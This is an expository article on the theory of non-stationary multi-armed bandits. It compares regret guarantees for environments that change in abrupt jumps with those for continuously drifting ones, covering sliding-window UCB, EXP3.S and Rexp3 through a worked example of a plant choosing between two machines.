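# Stable stretches versus continuous drift in sequential decision problems: what can be guaranteed in each

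## What does it mean for a decision problem to change over time?

In a sequential decision problem, a learner acts many times, sees what each action earns, and uses that record to choose the next action. The problem is stationary if its probabilities stay the same over time and non-stationary if they change. Much of the classical theory assumes a stationary problem, where an action with a good average today will have the same average next year, but prices, tastes, traffic and machines change. Researchers mostly model change in one of two ways. In the first, the probabilities stay fixed for a stretch, jump, and then stay fixed again, as when a factory switches to a new supplier. In the second, they change a little all the time, as when a machine wears. *Incentivized Exploration of Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (2024) treats these as the two commonly used models and calls them "abruptly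 changing" and "continuously changing" environments.

### A plant with two machines

The simplest sequential decision problem is the multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). The learner chooses among K actions, called arms, over a horizon of T rounds. In each round it plays one arm and receives a reward, usually between 0 and 1, that varies randomly around that arm's mean. It does not see what rewards the other arms would have given.

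A plant operator processes one batch of raw material per round on one of two machines, A and B. The reward is the yield, the share of the batch that is saleable. The operator does not know the mean yield of either machine, and always using A would never reveal whether B is better. Sending a batch to B to learn about B is exploration, while sending it to the machine with the better record is exploitation. A batch used for one cannot be used for the other.

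Upper-confidence-bound (UCB) learning is a standard way to strike the balance when the means do not change. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, gave the version that most later work starts from. After t rounds, n of them on a given arm, the learner computes for that arm the index

average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

and plays the arm with the highest index. Suppose that after 100 rounds the plant has used A 80 times with an average yield of 0.60, and B 20 times with an average of 0.50. The added term is about 0.34 for A and 0.68 for B, so the indices are 0.94 and 1.18 and the next batch goes to B. As Slivkins (2019) explains in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, an arm can have a high index because its average is high or because the learner has hardly tried it, and either is a reason to play it.

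To derive the guarantee, Slivkins uses a slightly wider added term, √(2 ln T / n), and shows that with probability at least 1 − 2/T² every arm's true mean stays within that distance of its observed average throughout. Suppose this holds and the learner plays an arm whose mean is lower than the best by a gap Δ. That arm's index must be at least as high as the best arm's index, which is at least the best mean. But its index is at most its own mean plus twice the added term. So Δ ≤ 2√(2 ln T / n), which rearranges to n ≤ 8 ln T / Δ². Each play of the arm loses Δ on average, so the total loss from that arm is at most about 8 ln T / Δ. If the machines have fixed means of 0.6 and 0.5, the bound of Auer and colleagues limits the expected loss to roughly 1,106 units of yield over a million rounds, compared with 100,000 for a plant that always uses the worse machine. Slivkins also derives a bound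 of order √(KT log T) that holds for gaps of any size.

This argument fails when the machines change, because an average of old yields no longer estimates the present mean. A UCB learner may also be slow to notice the change, since it tries a losing arm only about ln t times in t rounds. Mechanics could overhaul B and make it the better machine long before the plant sent it another batch. Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, finds that low noise does not remove the need to keep exploring. Even if a single batch revealed a machine's mean yield almost exactly, the plant would still have to keep checking a machine that may improve while nobody uses it. Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Hedging the Drift*, describe the learner's problem as a trilemma between exploration, exploitation and adaptation to change.

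In a real plant, today's choice can alter tomorrow's situation. A bandit leaves this out, but a Markov decision process (MDP) includes it. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every current state and action. Running A at high speed, for example, may earn more now but leave A in worse condition for the next round. A good policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each state, must weigh both effects. A bandit is an MDP with a single state. In a changing MDP, the rewards, the transition probabilities or both depend on the date as well as on the state and action.

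### Three measures of change

Let μ_t(a) be the mean reward of arm a in round t. An environment is piecewise stationary with L segments if the horizon can be divided into L consecutive segments such that every μ_t(a) is constant within each segment. The first round of each new segment is a change-point, so there are L − 1 change-points. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (Garivier and Moulines, 2008) counts these "breakpoints" rather than the segments, so formulas in the literature can differ by one.

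An environment drifts with limit δ if no mean moves by more than δ between one round and the next:

|μ_{t+1}(a) − μ_t(a)| ≤ δ for every arm a and every round t.

The definition meaningfully restricts drift only when δ is small. *On Abruptly-Changing and Slowly-Varying Multiarmed Bandit Problems* (2018) makes the limit shrink with the horizon T, as T to the power −κ for some known positive κ, so a larger κ means slower drift.

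The variation budget V comes from Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*. It is a cap on the total movement over the whole horizon, where each round contributes the largest change in any arm:

Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} max_a |μ_{t+1}(a) − μ_t(a)| ≤ V.

We can compute all three measures from six rounds at the plant. B has a mean yield of 0.50 throughout, while A's falls from 0.60 to 0.30, either all at once or in equal steps. The table gives the smallest value of each measure that fits each sequence.

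| Course of A | Mean yield of A in rounds 1 to 6 | L | V | δ | δT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.80 |
| Drift | 0.60, 0.54, 0.48, 0.42, 0.36, 0.30 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.36 |

V is 0.30 in both cases, because the jump is one change of 0.30 and the drift is five changes of 0.06. L differs because under drift every round is its own segment. V counts only the largest change in each round, so if B had also lost 0.10 in the round when A jumped, V would still be 0.30. If B had lost it in a different round, V would be 0.40.

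There are at most T − 1 changes, each no larger than δ, so V ≤ δ(T − 1) < δT. This bound is nearly exact for steady drift but, as the last column shows, very loose for rare jumps. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, each jump adds at most 1 to V, so V ≤ L − 1. A bound on V therefore allows drift, jumps and mixtures of the two. Besbes and colleagues illustrate this with two patterns of change that have the same budget of 3, one spreading it over the whole horizon and the other using it up in the first third. *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) points out that environments that drift at a bounded speed form a smaller class than those with bounded total variation. Cheung and colleagues call any environment with a bounded V "drifting", even if it jumps, so a theorem about drifting environments may not assume small steps.

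L records how often the means change but not by how much. Cheung and colleagues object that T tiny changes count as T switches even when V is far below T, and *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* (2021) also argues that the count can grossly overstate the non-stationarity. V records the total amount of change, without the number or timing of the changes. All three measures can also register changes that make no difference to the decision. If poor raw material lowers both machines' yields by 0.20, V rises by 0.20 even though the same machine is still better. Suk (2024), in *Adaptive Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits*, avoids this by measuring how smoothly the gaps between arms change, regardless of how the rewards themselves change. Each measure also uses a single number for all the arms. *Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits with Heterogeneous Arm Classes* (2026)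 describes the classical formulations as tied to a single global budget, L or V, and instead lets different groups of arms jump at different frequencies.

### Regret against the best arm of the moment

Regret is the expected reward that a learner loses relative to some benchmark, and in a changing world the choice of benchmark matters a great deal. Dynamic regret uses an oracle that plays the currently best arm in every round. If a_t is the arm that the learner plays in round t,

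dynamic regret = Σ_{t=1}^{T} max_a μ_t(a) − E[ Σ_{t=1}^{T} μ_t(a_t) ].

The oracle knows each day's mean yields but not how a particular batch will turn out. The older alternative compares the learner with the best fixed arm, the one that would have earned the most if played throughout. The first term then becomes max_a Σ_t μ_t(a), with the maximum outside the sum instead of inside it.

In a stationary problem, the best fixed arm and the dynamic oracle earn the same amount. Suppose instead that machine A has a mean yield of 0.7 and machine B 0.3, and that they swap yields every 100 rounds for 1,000 rounds. Either machine alone earns 500, while the dynamic oracle earns 700. A plant that always uses A has zero regret against the best fixed arm, but it earns 200 less than the dynamic oracle, a loss of 0.2 per round that continues as long as the yields keep alternating. A plant that uses the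 worse machine for the first 10 rounds of each block, then switches to the better one, loses 4 per block and 40 in total against the dynamic oracle. It earns 660, so its regret against the best fixed arm is minus 160.

*Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2022) connects the two benchmarks by limiting how many times the oracle may switch arms. Its smallest example has three rounds and three arms, each of which has mean 1 in one round and 0 in the other two. The oracle earns 1 with no switches, 2 with one switch and 3 with two. The paper also uses the difference between the benchmarks to explain why the regret rate can be larger in a more constrained environment. A learner can keep regret against the best fixed arm near √T even if an adversary picks the rewards. The best rate against the dynamic oracle is of order V^(1/3)T^(2/3), which is larger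 for any V that stays constant as T grows. The first rate is smaller because the best fixed arm is a weaker benchmark, so rates from papers that use different benchmarks are not comparable.

Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than T, so that regret divided by T goes to zero. Besbes and colleagues call a learner with sublinear regret long-run average optimal. Regret of exactly T^(2/3) would be 10,000 after a million rounds, or 0.01 per round, and would fall to 0.001 per round after a billion rounds. If regret is linear, the loss per round never goes to zero. A plant with regret 0.05T loses five per cent of a batch in every round, however long it has been learning.

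Linear regret is sometimes unavoidable. If the yields keep moving at the same pace forever, V grows in proportion to T, and Besbes and colleagues prove that for such a budget every learner has linear regret in the worst case. Learners can then be compared only by the size of their loss per round. The worst case is defined over a class of environments, such as all those with a given V, and a learner's worst-case regret is its largest regret over that class. The minimax rate is the smallest worst-case regret any learner can achieve, as a function of T and the measure of change.

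### Other ways to sort change

Whether an environment jumps or drifts is only one question about how it changes. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) offers the broadest classification, for MDPs. Under the form of change, it lists piecewise change and Lipschitz change. Lipschitz change limits how fast a reward or transition function can change over time, which is a more general version of the drift limit. The classification also includes two properties besides the form of change.

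One way to describe a change is by its scope, meaning which parts of the problem change. These may be the rewards, the transition probabilities, the available actions, or what the learner can observe. Most of the surveyed work lets the rewards or transition probabilities change and holds the rest fixed.

The other is the driver, or what causes the change. Change is passive if it happens regardless of what the learner does, active if the learner's behaviour influences it, and hybrid if both are at work. Khetarpal and colleagues call a fourth case stationary, in which tasks vary but come from one fixed distribution. Humidity that lowers the plant's yields is a passive driver, wear through use is an active one, and a real machine is exposed to both. Bandit theory makes a closely related distinction between restless and rested change. Khetarpal and colleagues report that a clear majority of experiments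 assume passive change, although the hybrid case seems to them the most representative of many real applications.

Changes can also recur. One example is a taxi-driving agent that meets a morning rush, a lunch hour and an evening rush every day. If it adapts only to current traffic, it forgets the other patterns and has to relearn them the next day. L, V and δ do not capture this repetition. They have the same values for a mean yield that goes from 0.5 to 0.3 and back to 0.5 as for one that goes from 0.5 to 0.3 to 0.1, but the oldest data become useful again only in the first case. When changes follow a rule of this kind, one can even describe the whole problem as a stationary process with a hidden state.

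The contrast between jumps and drift applies across all these distinctions, and researchers often say that theory is easier for stable stretches. Within a stretch, all observations of an arm share one mean, so averaging more of them gives a better estimate. Under drift, no two observations need share a mean. *Regret Bounds for Generalized Linear Bandits under Parameter Drift* observes that piecewise analyses rely on the environment being stationary far enough from a switch, and argues that they therefore teach little about the difficulties of non-stationarity. But a setting that makes proofs easier may not make the learner's task easier. The two six-round histories of machine A have the same total variation, and the plant ends up in the same place in both. The question is whether the best guarantee any learner can offer depends on whether the change comes in jumps or as drift.

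## What can be guaranteed when the environment is stable between changes?

Within a stable segment, the average yield of machine A is an unbiased estimate of its current mean. If yields are between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of an average over n batches is at most 1/(2√n), which is 0.05 after 100 batches and 0.025 after 400.

An average that spans a change-point is biased. If A's mean yield drops from 0.60 to 0.30 and the plant averages 50 batches from each side of the drop, the result will be close to 0.45, which was never A's mean yield. Averaging 500 batches from each side would only bring the result closer to 0.45. In a piecewise stationary problem, the plant can remove this bias by discarding all data from before the change, but under drift, any average over several rounds keeps some bias.

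A stable segment of h rounds is a stationary problem with horizon h, so any guarantee for stationary problems also applies to a learner that restarts when the segment begins. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (Wei and Srivastava, 2021) collects several such guarantees. With K arms, UCB loses at most 10√((K − 1)h ln h). MOSS, a variant whose exploration term for an arm falls to zero once that arm has been played h/K times, loses at most 49√(Kh). No learner can guarantee a loss below √(Kh)/20, so MOSS has the best possible rate. But its constant is so large that, with two arms, UCB's bound is smaller until h reaches about e^48.

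### The rate for a learner that restarts at every change

Suppose that someone tells the plant when each change happens, but not what has changed. The plant can then restart MOSS at every change-point. If the L segments have lengths h₁, …, h_L, its total regret is at most

49√K · (√h₁ + √h₂ + … + √h_L).

The lengths add up to T, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

(√h₁ + … + √h_L)² ≤ L · (h₁ + … + h_L) = LT.

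The regret is therefore at most 49√(KLT). The two sides of the inequality are equal when all segments have the same length, so evenly spaced changes are the worst arrangement. For a million rounds in four equal segments, the square roots of the segment lengths add up to 2,000. If one segment has 970,000 rounds and the other three have 10,000 each, the sum is only about 1,285. Quadrupling the number of segments doubles the bound, but the regret per round still goes to zero as long as L grows more slowly than T.

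No learner can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. If there are L equal segments and each starts a new problem of the hardest stationary kind, chosen independently of the earlier ones, then data from earlier segments are useless. Any learner therefore loses at least √(KT/L)/20 per segment in the worst case, or √(KLT)/20 in total, even if it knows the change-points. *A Near-Optimal Change-Detection Based Algorithm for Piecewise-Stationary Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2019) proves a lower bound that depends on both L and K, whereas the best earlier bound, of order √T, depended on neither.

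### Forgetting old data

In a real plant, the learner does not know when the machines change. It can test for changes and restart when it finds one, or it can keep forgetting old data regardless, most crudely by restarting on a fixed schedule. *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia* (Mendelson and Tadmor, 2025) shows that restarting a learner on a schedule that divides the horizon into d equal runs can lose √(KdT)/20 even if nothing ever changes, which is √d times the stationary lower bound.

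Garivier and Moulines analyse two smoother methods. Discounted UCB, which Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed in 2006, multiplies the weight of every past observation by a factor γ, slightly below 1, in each round. An observation from round s then has weight γ^(t−s) in round t. Let N be the sum of the weights of an arm's observations and n the sum over all arms. For rewards between 0 and 1, the arm's index is

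weighted average reward + 2√(ξ ln n / N),

where ξ is a constant above 1/2. Sliding-window UCB, which Garivier and Moulines introduced, gives full weight to the last w rounds and none to anything older. If N now counts an arm's plays within the window, its index is

average reward within the window + √(ξ ln min(t, w) / N).

Both methods phase out misleading averages and make the learner return to neglected arms. If the plant stops using machine B, B's old batches drop out of the window one by one, N falls, and B's index rises until the plant tries it again. Under ordinary UCB, N never falls, so an idle machine's index rises only through the slow growth of ln t.

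The analysis of sliding-window UCB divides the rounds into two groups. A round is contaminated if a change-point lies within the last w rounds. Each of the L − 1 change-points contaminates at most w rounds, and the proof simply assumes that the learner plays the wrong arm in all of them. In every other round, the whole window comes from the current segment, the bias is exactly zero, and the stationary argument applies. An inferior arm can then have the highest index only if the learner has badly misjudged a mean, which is rare, or if the arm has fewer than about 4ξ ln w / Δ² plays in the window. Here Δ is the smallest gap between the arm and the best arm in any round when it is not the best. In any block of w rounds, the learner can make at most that many plays of an arm so thinly sampled, and the horizon contains about T/w blocks. The expected number of plays of an inferior arm is therefore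 at most about

C · (T ln w)/w + (L − 1)w,

where C is about 4ξ/Δ² plus a constant.

A longer window reduces the first term, because the plant relearns which machine is inferior less often, but increases the second, because the plant takes longer to recover from each change. Garivier and Moulines choose w = 2√(T ln T / (L − 1)), which makes the total of order √((L − 1)T ln T) for fixed gaps. For a million rounds with four change-points, the window is about 3,700 batches and about 15,000 rounds are contaminated, or 1.5 per cent of the horizon. With a hundred change-points, the window shrinks to about 740 batches.

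Discounted UCB needs one more step in the proof, because observations from before a change lose weight but never drop out. In this step, Garivier and Moulines wait after each change-point until the remaining bias is smaller than half the exploration term. The other half covers random noise. Their choice of γ = 1 − ¼√((L − 1)/T) is 0.9995 in the example with four changes. The weights then add up to at most 2,000, so the learner's memory is comparable to a window of 2,000 rounds. The bound is larger than the sliding-window bound by a factor of order √(ln T).

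Both choices require knowing the horizon T and the number of changes in advance. *On Abruptly-Changing and Slowly-Varying Multiarmed Bandit Problems* removes the need to know the horizon by letting the window grow with time. If the number of changes grows like T^ν, for a known ν below 1, the window grows like t^((1−ν)/2) and the regret is of order T^((1+ν)/2) ln T. If changes keep arriving at a constant rate, however, the best window stays the same size regardless of the horizon, and the regret bound is linear in T. At one change per 10,000 rounds, Garivier and Moulines' formula gives a window of about 600 rounds.

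Forgetting also limits accuracy within a long stable stretch, because an estimate from a window of w rounds never becomes more accurate than w observations allow, however long the stretch lasts. This limit led to an error in a widely used proof. *Weighted Linear Bandits for Non-Stationary Environments* (Russac, Vernade and Cappé, 2019) extends discounting to linear bandits, where the mean reward is a weighted sum of an action's known features and the learner estimates the weights. Its analysis relies on a confidence bound that was supposed to hold in all rounds at once while its width stayed below a fixed limit. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Discounted Least Squares* (Wu, 2026) disproves this bound with the example of a single action whose mean never changes. Old noise fades from the discounted average but new noise keeps arriving, so the average keeps fluctuating and eventually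 crosses any fixed limit. The bound does hold at each fixed round, and Wu makes it hold in all rounds at once by letting its width grow like √(ln t) with the round number t. Garivier and Moulines's proof for ordinary bandits does not depend on the false bound, because it adds up the chances of error round by round.

*Ballad* (2026) tests sliding-window UCB for choosing among language models during an automated search for heuristics, because a model that contributes early in the search may later stop producing improvements. Any model that has not been played within the window gets an infinite index, which forces the learner to try it again.

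### EXP3.S: a small share for every arm

EXP3.S achieves the √(KLT) rate, up to a logarithm, without a window. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, designed it for rewards that an adversary may choose. The learner keeps a positive score for each arm, all equal at the start. In every round it

- picks an arm at random, uniformly with a small probability η and otherwise in proportion to the scores;
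- divides the reward by the probability with which it picked that arm, which makes up for the rounds when it does not see the arm;
- multiplies the arm's score by e raised to the power η/K times this adjusted reward; and
- adds to every arm's score a fraction eα/K of the previous total of all scores, where α is usually 1/T.

The last step keeps every machine's share of the total score at about α/K or more at the start of a segment. Without it, the share of a machine that had yielded badly for a long time could become tiny, and the machine would need a similarly long time to catch up after an overhaul. The floor means that a machine that becomes the best has to make up a factor of at most K/α. Because scores grow exponentially with adjusted rewards, this takes an amount of reward proportional only to ln(K/α).

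The proof adds up this cost over S segments, where S is one plus the number of times the best arm changes. With α = 1/T, the regret is at most

K(S ln(KT) + e)/η + (e − 1)ηT.

The first term is the cost of catching up, and a larger η reduces it. The second is mainly the cost of random exploration, and a larger η increases it. The best η makes the two equal and gives

2√(e − 1) · √(KT(S ln(KT) + e)),

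which is of order √(KST ln(KT)). For two machines, a million rounds and five segments, η is about 0.009 and the bound is about 32,000, or 0.032 per round.

S is at most L and can be much smaller, because a change that leaves the same arm best raises L but not S. The guarantee that Auer and colleagues proved for EXP3.S holds for every sequence of rewards, so the means need not be constant even within a segment. The √(KLT) rate therefore depends less on stable stretches than the restarting argument suggests, since it is enough that the best arm seldom changes.

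The regret bound for EXP3.S also grows more slowly with the number of arms, K, than the bound for discounted UCB does. *Nearly Optimal Adaptive Procedure with Change Detection for Piecewise-Stationary Bandit* (2018) gives the bound for discounted UCB as K√(LT) ln T, which is proportional to K instead of √K. But EXP3.S achieves its bound only if the learner uses S to choose η. If the learner sets η without knowing S, the bound becomes proportional to S instead of √S, which makes it about five times as large for 25 segments.

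### When the gap is small

The bounds for discounted and sliding-window UCB contain 1/Δ², where Δ is the gap between two arms' mean rewards, so they become useless when the arms are nearly equal. The bound for EXP3.S does not depend on the gap. Russac and other researchers obtained rates of order T^(2/3) for forgetting methods when the gap may be arbitrarily small, but it was unclear whether better proofs could reduce the rate to √T.

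For sliding-window UCB, the answer is no. Mendelson and Tadmor prove that for any window of at least K rounds, some problem with at most one change-point costs it at least

(1/20) · min{T, (K ln T)^(1/3) T^(2/3)}.

Long windows do badly on one problem and short windows on another. In the first, a single change leaves the learner with misleading data for about w rounds, which adds regret of order w. In the second, nothing changes, but the gap between the arms is of order √(K ln w / w), too small for w observations to resolve reliably. Because good data keep dropping out of the window, the learner must spend a fixed fraction of all rounds on inferior arms, which adds regret of order T√(K ln w / w). The two amounts are of the same order when w is of order (K ln T)^(1/3) T^(2/3), and a window of any other length makes one of them larger. On the same class of problems, EXP3.S has regret of order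 √(KT ln(KT)).

This difference in rates matters only over very long horizons. With two arms and a million rounds, the lower bound for sliding-window UCB is about 1,500, while the guarantee for EXP3.S with one change is about 20,900. The lower bound exceeds the guarantee only beyond about 10¹³ rounds.

On short horizons the ranking can reverse. Garivier and Moulines simulated three arms over 10,000 rounds. The first two had success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 throughout, while the third had 0.4 except between rounds 3,000 and 5,000, when it had 0.9. Discounted and sliding-window UCB, tuned to the horizon and the number of changes, adapted considerably faster than a tuned EXP3.S. Ordinary UCB switched to the third arm quickly when it improved, because it had few earlier observations of that arm, but took very long to switch away after the arm got worse. After 2,000 plays at 0.9, the arm's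 average reward would take about 8,000 plays at 0.4 to fall to 0.5, and only 5,000 rounds remained.

### The cost of an idle arm

When the gaps between arms are fixed, an informed learner that restarts at every change-point can do much better than √(KLT), because its regret in each segment is only logarithmic. Garivier and Moulines proved that a learner that does not know the change-points cannot achieve this improvement, even if there is only one change. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Non-Stationary Means* (Jones, Brennan and colleagues, 2021) presents a shorter proof from the textbook by Lattimore and Szepesvári.

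Suppose that machine A is better than B by Δ in every round, and that the learner's regret over T rounds is R. Each batch run on B adds Δ to the regret, so the expected number of batches on B is R/Δ. If we divide the horizon into M equal blocks, then in at least one of them the expected number of batches on B is at most R/(ΔM). We then change the problem in that block only, raising B's mean by a little more than 2Δ, so that B is better than A there by at least Δ.

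The learner can discover this only by using B, and it needs on the order of 1/Δ² batches to tell the new mean from the old one. If M is a suitable multiple of ΔR, the learner will probably run too few batches. With a probability that does not shrink as T grows, it continues as before and spends at least half of the block on A. The block is T/M rounds long, which is of order T/(ΔR), and each round spent on A adds at least Δ to the loss. The total loss is therefore of order T/R. In Jones and colleagues' version, it is at least T/(22R) for large T.

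As written, the proof uses two change-points, since B's improvement ends with the block. But a single change is enough, because the loss has already occurred by the end of the block and the regret could not be smaller if B stayed better for the rest of the horizon.

The product of the regrets on the stationary problem and the changed one is at least T/22, so lowering one raises the lower bound on the other. At least one of them must be √(T/22) or more, so no learner can beat order √T on both problems. Garivier and Moulines stress that this holds for a fixed gap. In the stationary case, √T is the worst-case rate only because the hardest gap shrinks as the horizon grows. With a fixed gap of 0.1 between two machines, the main term of UCB's stationary bound is about 2,200 after a trillion rounds, while √T is a million. *Efficient Change-Point Detection for Tackling Piecewise-Stationary Bandits*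 (2019) concludes that a learner with regret of order √T on every piecewise stationary problem cannot also have logarithmic regret on the easy ones.

For UCB, whose stationary regret is of order ln T, the theorem gives a loss of order T/ln T after one change. The worst-case loss is larger still, because Mendelson and Tadmor construct single changes after which UCB's regret is a fixed fraction of T. In one example, both machines yield nothing for the first 24,000 of a million rounds, so UCB uses each 12,000 times. After that, A yields 1 and B yields 0.05 every round. The indices are tied at the change, so UCB picks B next with probability one half. If it does, B's average rises faster than its exploration term shrinks, while A's average stays at zero and its exploration term never exceeds 0.048 within the horizon. UCB therefore never tries A again and loses 0.95 in almost every remaining round.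 Averaged over the tie-break, the regret is about 464,000.

In both arguments, the regret comes from an arm that improves while the learner is not playing it. If the arm being played gets worse, the learner sees its rewards fall, but it cannot see an idle arm improve. Wei, Hong and Lu, in *Tracking the Best Expert in Non-stationary Stochastic Environments*, confirm that the missing observations are the cause. When the number of changes and the total variance of the rewards are both bounded, regret can stay constant as T grows if the learner sees every arm's reward in every round. If it sees only the reward of the arm it plays, regret must grow with T, even when the total movement of the means is also bounded. This lower bound does not apply when rewards can only decline, because an idle arm then never improves.

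A learner has to test its idle arms, and Jones and colleagues work out roughly how often. Suppose that every inferior arm is worse by Δ and that the learner tests each one with probability p per round. The tests cost about pKTΔ over the horizon. If one of these arms becomes the best by a margin of Δ, the learner needs about 1/Δ² tests to notice, which takes 1/(pΔ²) rounds and costs 1/(pΔ). Over about L changes this adds up to L/(pΔ). The two costs are equal when

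p = √(L/(KT)) / Δ,

and each is then √(KLT), the same rate as for a learner that restarts at known change-points. For two machines with a gap of 0.1, five changes and a million rounds, p is about 0.016, so the plant should use about one batch in 63 to check the machine it believes to be worse.

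## What can be guaranteed when the environment never stops drifting?

Suppose that machine A's mean yield may move by up to δ in every round, and the plant needs to estimate the current mean. Only the latest batch has that mean, and a single batch is mostly noise. Averaging in older batches reduces the noise but can add bias, because the older a batch is, the further its mean may be from the current one. The plant can only choose how much bias to accept in return for less noise, whereas after a jump it could discard the old data.

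### How much of the past to use

If the plant has run A in each of the last w rounds, the average yield over those rounds has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√w). The mean of j rounds ago lies within jδ of the current mean, so the bias is at most the average of 0, δ, 2δ and so on up to (w − 1)δ, which is about δw/2. Leaving out the factor of one half that both share, the error is of order

1/√w + δw.

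A longer window reduces the noise term and increases the bias term. They are equal when w^(3/2) = 1/δ, which means that

w = δ^(−2/3), and each term is then δ^(1/3).

The table gives both terms for two speeds of drift, at the balanced window and at windows four times shorter and four times longer.

| δ | Window w | Noise, 1/√w | Bias, δw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.0025 |
| 0.000001 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
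| 0.000001 | 40,000 | 0.005 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 25 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 400 | 0.05 | 0.4 |

If the machine drifts a thousand times faster, the best window is a hundred times shorter and the error is ten times larger. To halve the error, the machine would have to drift eight times more slowly. At δ = 0.000001, the plant's estimate of A's yield is about as accurate after 10,000 rounds as it will ever be, whereas in a stable stretch it would keep improving for as long as the stretch lasted.

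This balance predates its use in bandit problems. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, trace it to work from the 1990s on learning to classify examples whose distribution drifts. When a learner uses the r most recent examples, the noise term is √(ν/r), where ν (the VC dimension) measures how rich the family of candidate classifiers is. If consecutive distributions differ by at most Δ, the best r gives an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3), and no method can improve on that order. The early methods needed to know Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal avoid this by starting with the latest example and doubling the sample for as long as the estimates from the last r and the last 2r examples agree to within the noise. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the best window's error, apart from a negligible logarithmic term. Their learner receives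 an example every round, whereas a bandit learner gets one only for the arm it plays.

### Restarting on a schedule

A bandit learner has to share its window among K arms. If it shares equally, each arm has w/K observations and the noise is of order √(K/w). To bound the bias over the whole horizon, consider a single movement of size v in some arm's mean. It can distort the learner's estimates by at most v, and only for the next w rounds, after which all the data from before the movement have left the window. Movements that add up to V therefore cause a total bias of at most wV, and the regret should be of order

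T√(K/w) + wV.

The two terms are equal when w = K^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3), and their sum is then of order (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3).

Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2018), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, split the error the same way for linear bandits with d features and get wV + dT/√w. The bias is harder to control than with separate arms because it depends on which combinations of features the learner tried. *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions* (2026) treats drift as an error in a fixed linear model. If the learner knows the budget, this gives the optimal dependence on T and V, up to logarithmic factors, even when the available actions change from round to round.

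The calculation above is only a sketch, since a learner that divides its rounds equally among the arms learns their means but earns no more reward than it would by choosing at random. Besbes and colleagues give a full proof for an algorithm called Rexp3, which divides the horizon into batches of b rounds and restarts EXP3 from scratch in each. EXP3 is EXP3.S without its last step, which gives every arm a small share of the total score. For any sequence of rewards, EXP3's regret over b rounds against the best fixed arm is at most 2√(e − 1) · √(bK ln K).

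What remains is to compare that fixed arm with the dynamic oracle. Let V_j be the total movement within batch j, and suppose that in some round the best fixed arm were behind another arm by more than 2V_j. Neither mean can move by more than V_j during the batch, so the other arm would have been ahead in every round, and the fixed arm could not have been the best. The best fixed arm is therefore never more than 2V_j behind, and loses at most 2bV_j over the batch. Adding up both losses over T/b batches gives, apart from rounding,

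2√(e − 1) · T√(K ln K / b) + 2bV.

Besbes and colleagues set the batch length to b = (K ln K)^(1/3)(T/V)^(2/3), which gives regret of order (K ln K · V)^(1/3)T^(2/3). For two machines, a million rounds and V = 1, each batch has 11,151 rounds and the regret bound, including constants, is about 52,000, or 0.052 per round. A machine that drifts steadily by 0.000001 per round has V = 1 over a million rounds, and the batch length is close to the window of 10,000 in the table.

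They also prove that no learner can achieve regret below order (KV)^(1/3)T^(2/3), so only the factor ln K separates Rexp3 from the best possible rate. The proof uses mean rewards that jump between blocks. Using a different subroutine removes the factor ln K. Zhang refines the rate by adding a second budget, for the total variance of the rewards, and determines the minimax regret for every pair of budgets to within one logarithmic factor.

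Rexp3 needs V in advance to set its batch length. In the 2019 version of the paper, Besbes and colleagues show how a wrong value affects the bound. If the learner assumes V and the true movement is V′, the bound is proportional to the larger of V^(1/3) and V′/V^(2/3). Overestimating the movement by a factor of eight doubles the bound, while underestimating it by the same factor quadruples the bound, so a shorter memory is the safer choice when V is uncertain.

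The same version replaces the abrupt restarts with EXP3.S, sets its exploration rate from V instead of the number of changes, and achieves the same regret rate up to a logarithmic factor. In simulations with two arms whose means followed opposite sine waves, with V = 3 and horizons of up to 300 million rounds, regret grew like T^0.680, close to the theoretical T^0.667. This confirms the upper bound but is weak evidence that sine waves are hard to follow, because the learner explores at random at a rate proportional to (V/T)^(1/3), which alone adds regret of order T^(2/3) whether or not the environment requires that exploration. In a further test where V grew like √T, the retuned learner's regret grew like T^0.812, against a theoretical exponent of 0.833, while EXP3.S with its original tuning had linear regret.

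### A loss that does not go away

A fixed V means that the environment drifts more slowly the longer the horizon is. That is a reasonable description of some problems. Yields lie between 0 and 1, so a machine that only wears and never recovers can contribute at most 1 to V, however long the plant runs it. But if the means also recover, because of repairs or the weather, say, the movement can go on forever. When δ stays fixed and the means keep moving at that speed, V is about δT, and the rate becomes

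(K · δT)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) = (Kδ)^(1/3) · T.

For a fixed number of arms, the regret is of order δ^(1/3)T. It is linear in T, as with any budget that grows in proportion to T, so the best a learner can guarantee is a steady loss of order δ^(1/3) per round. Besbes and colleagues note that this agrees with an earlier finding of linear regret when the means follow a Brownian motion.

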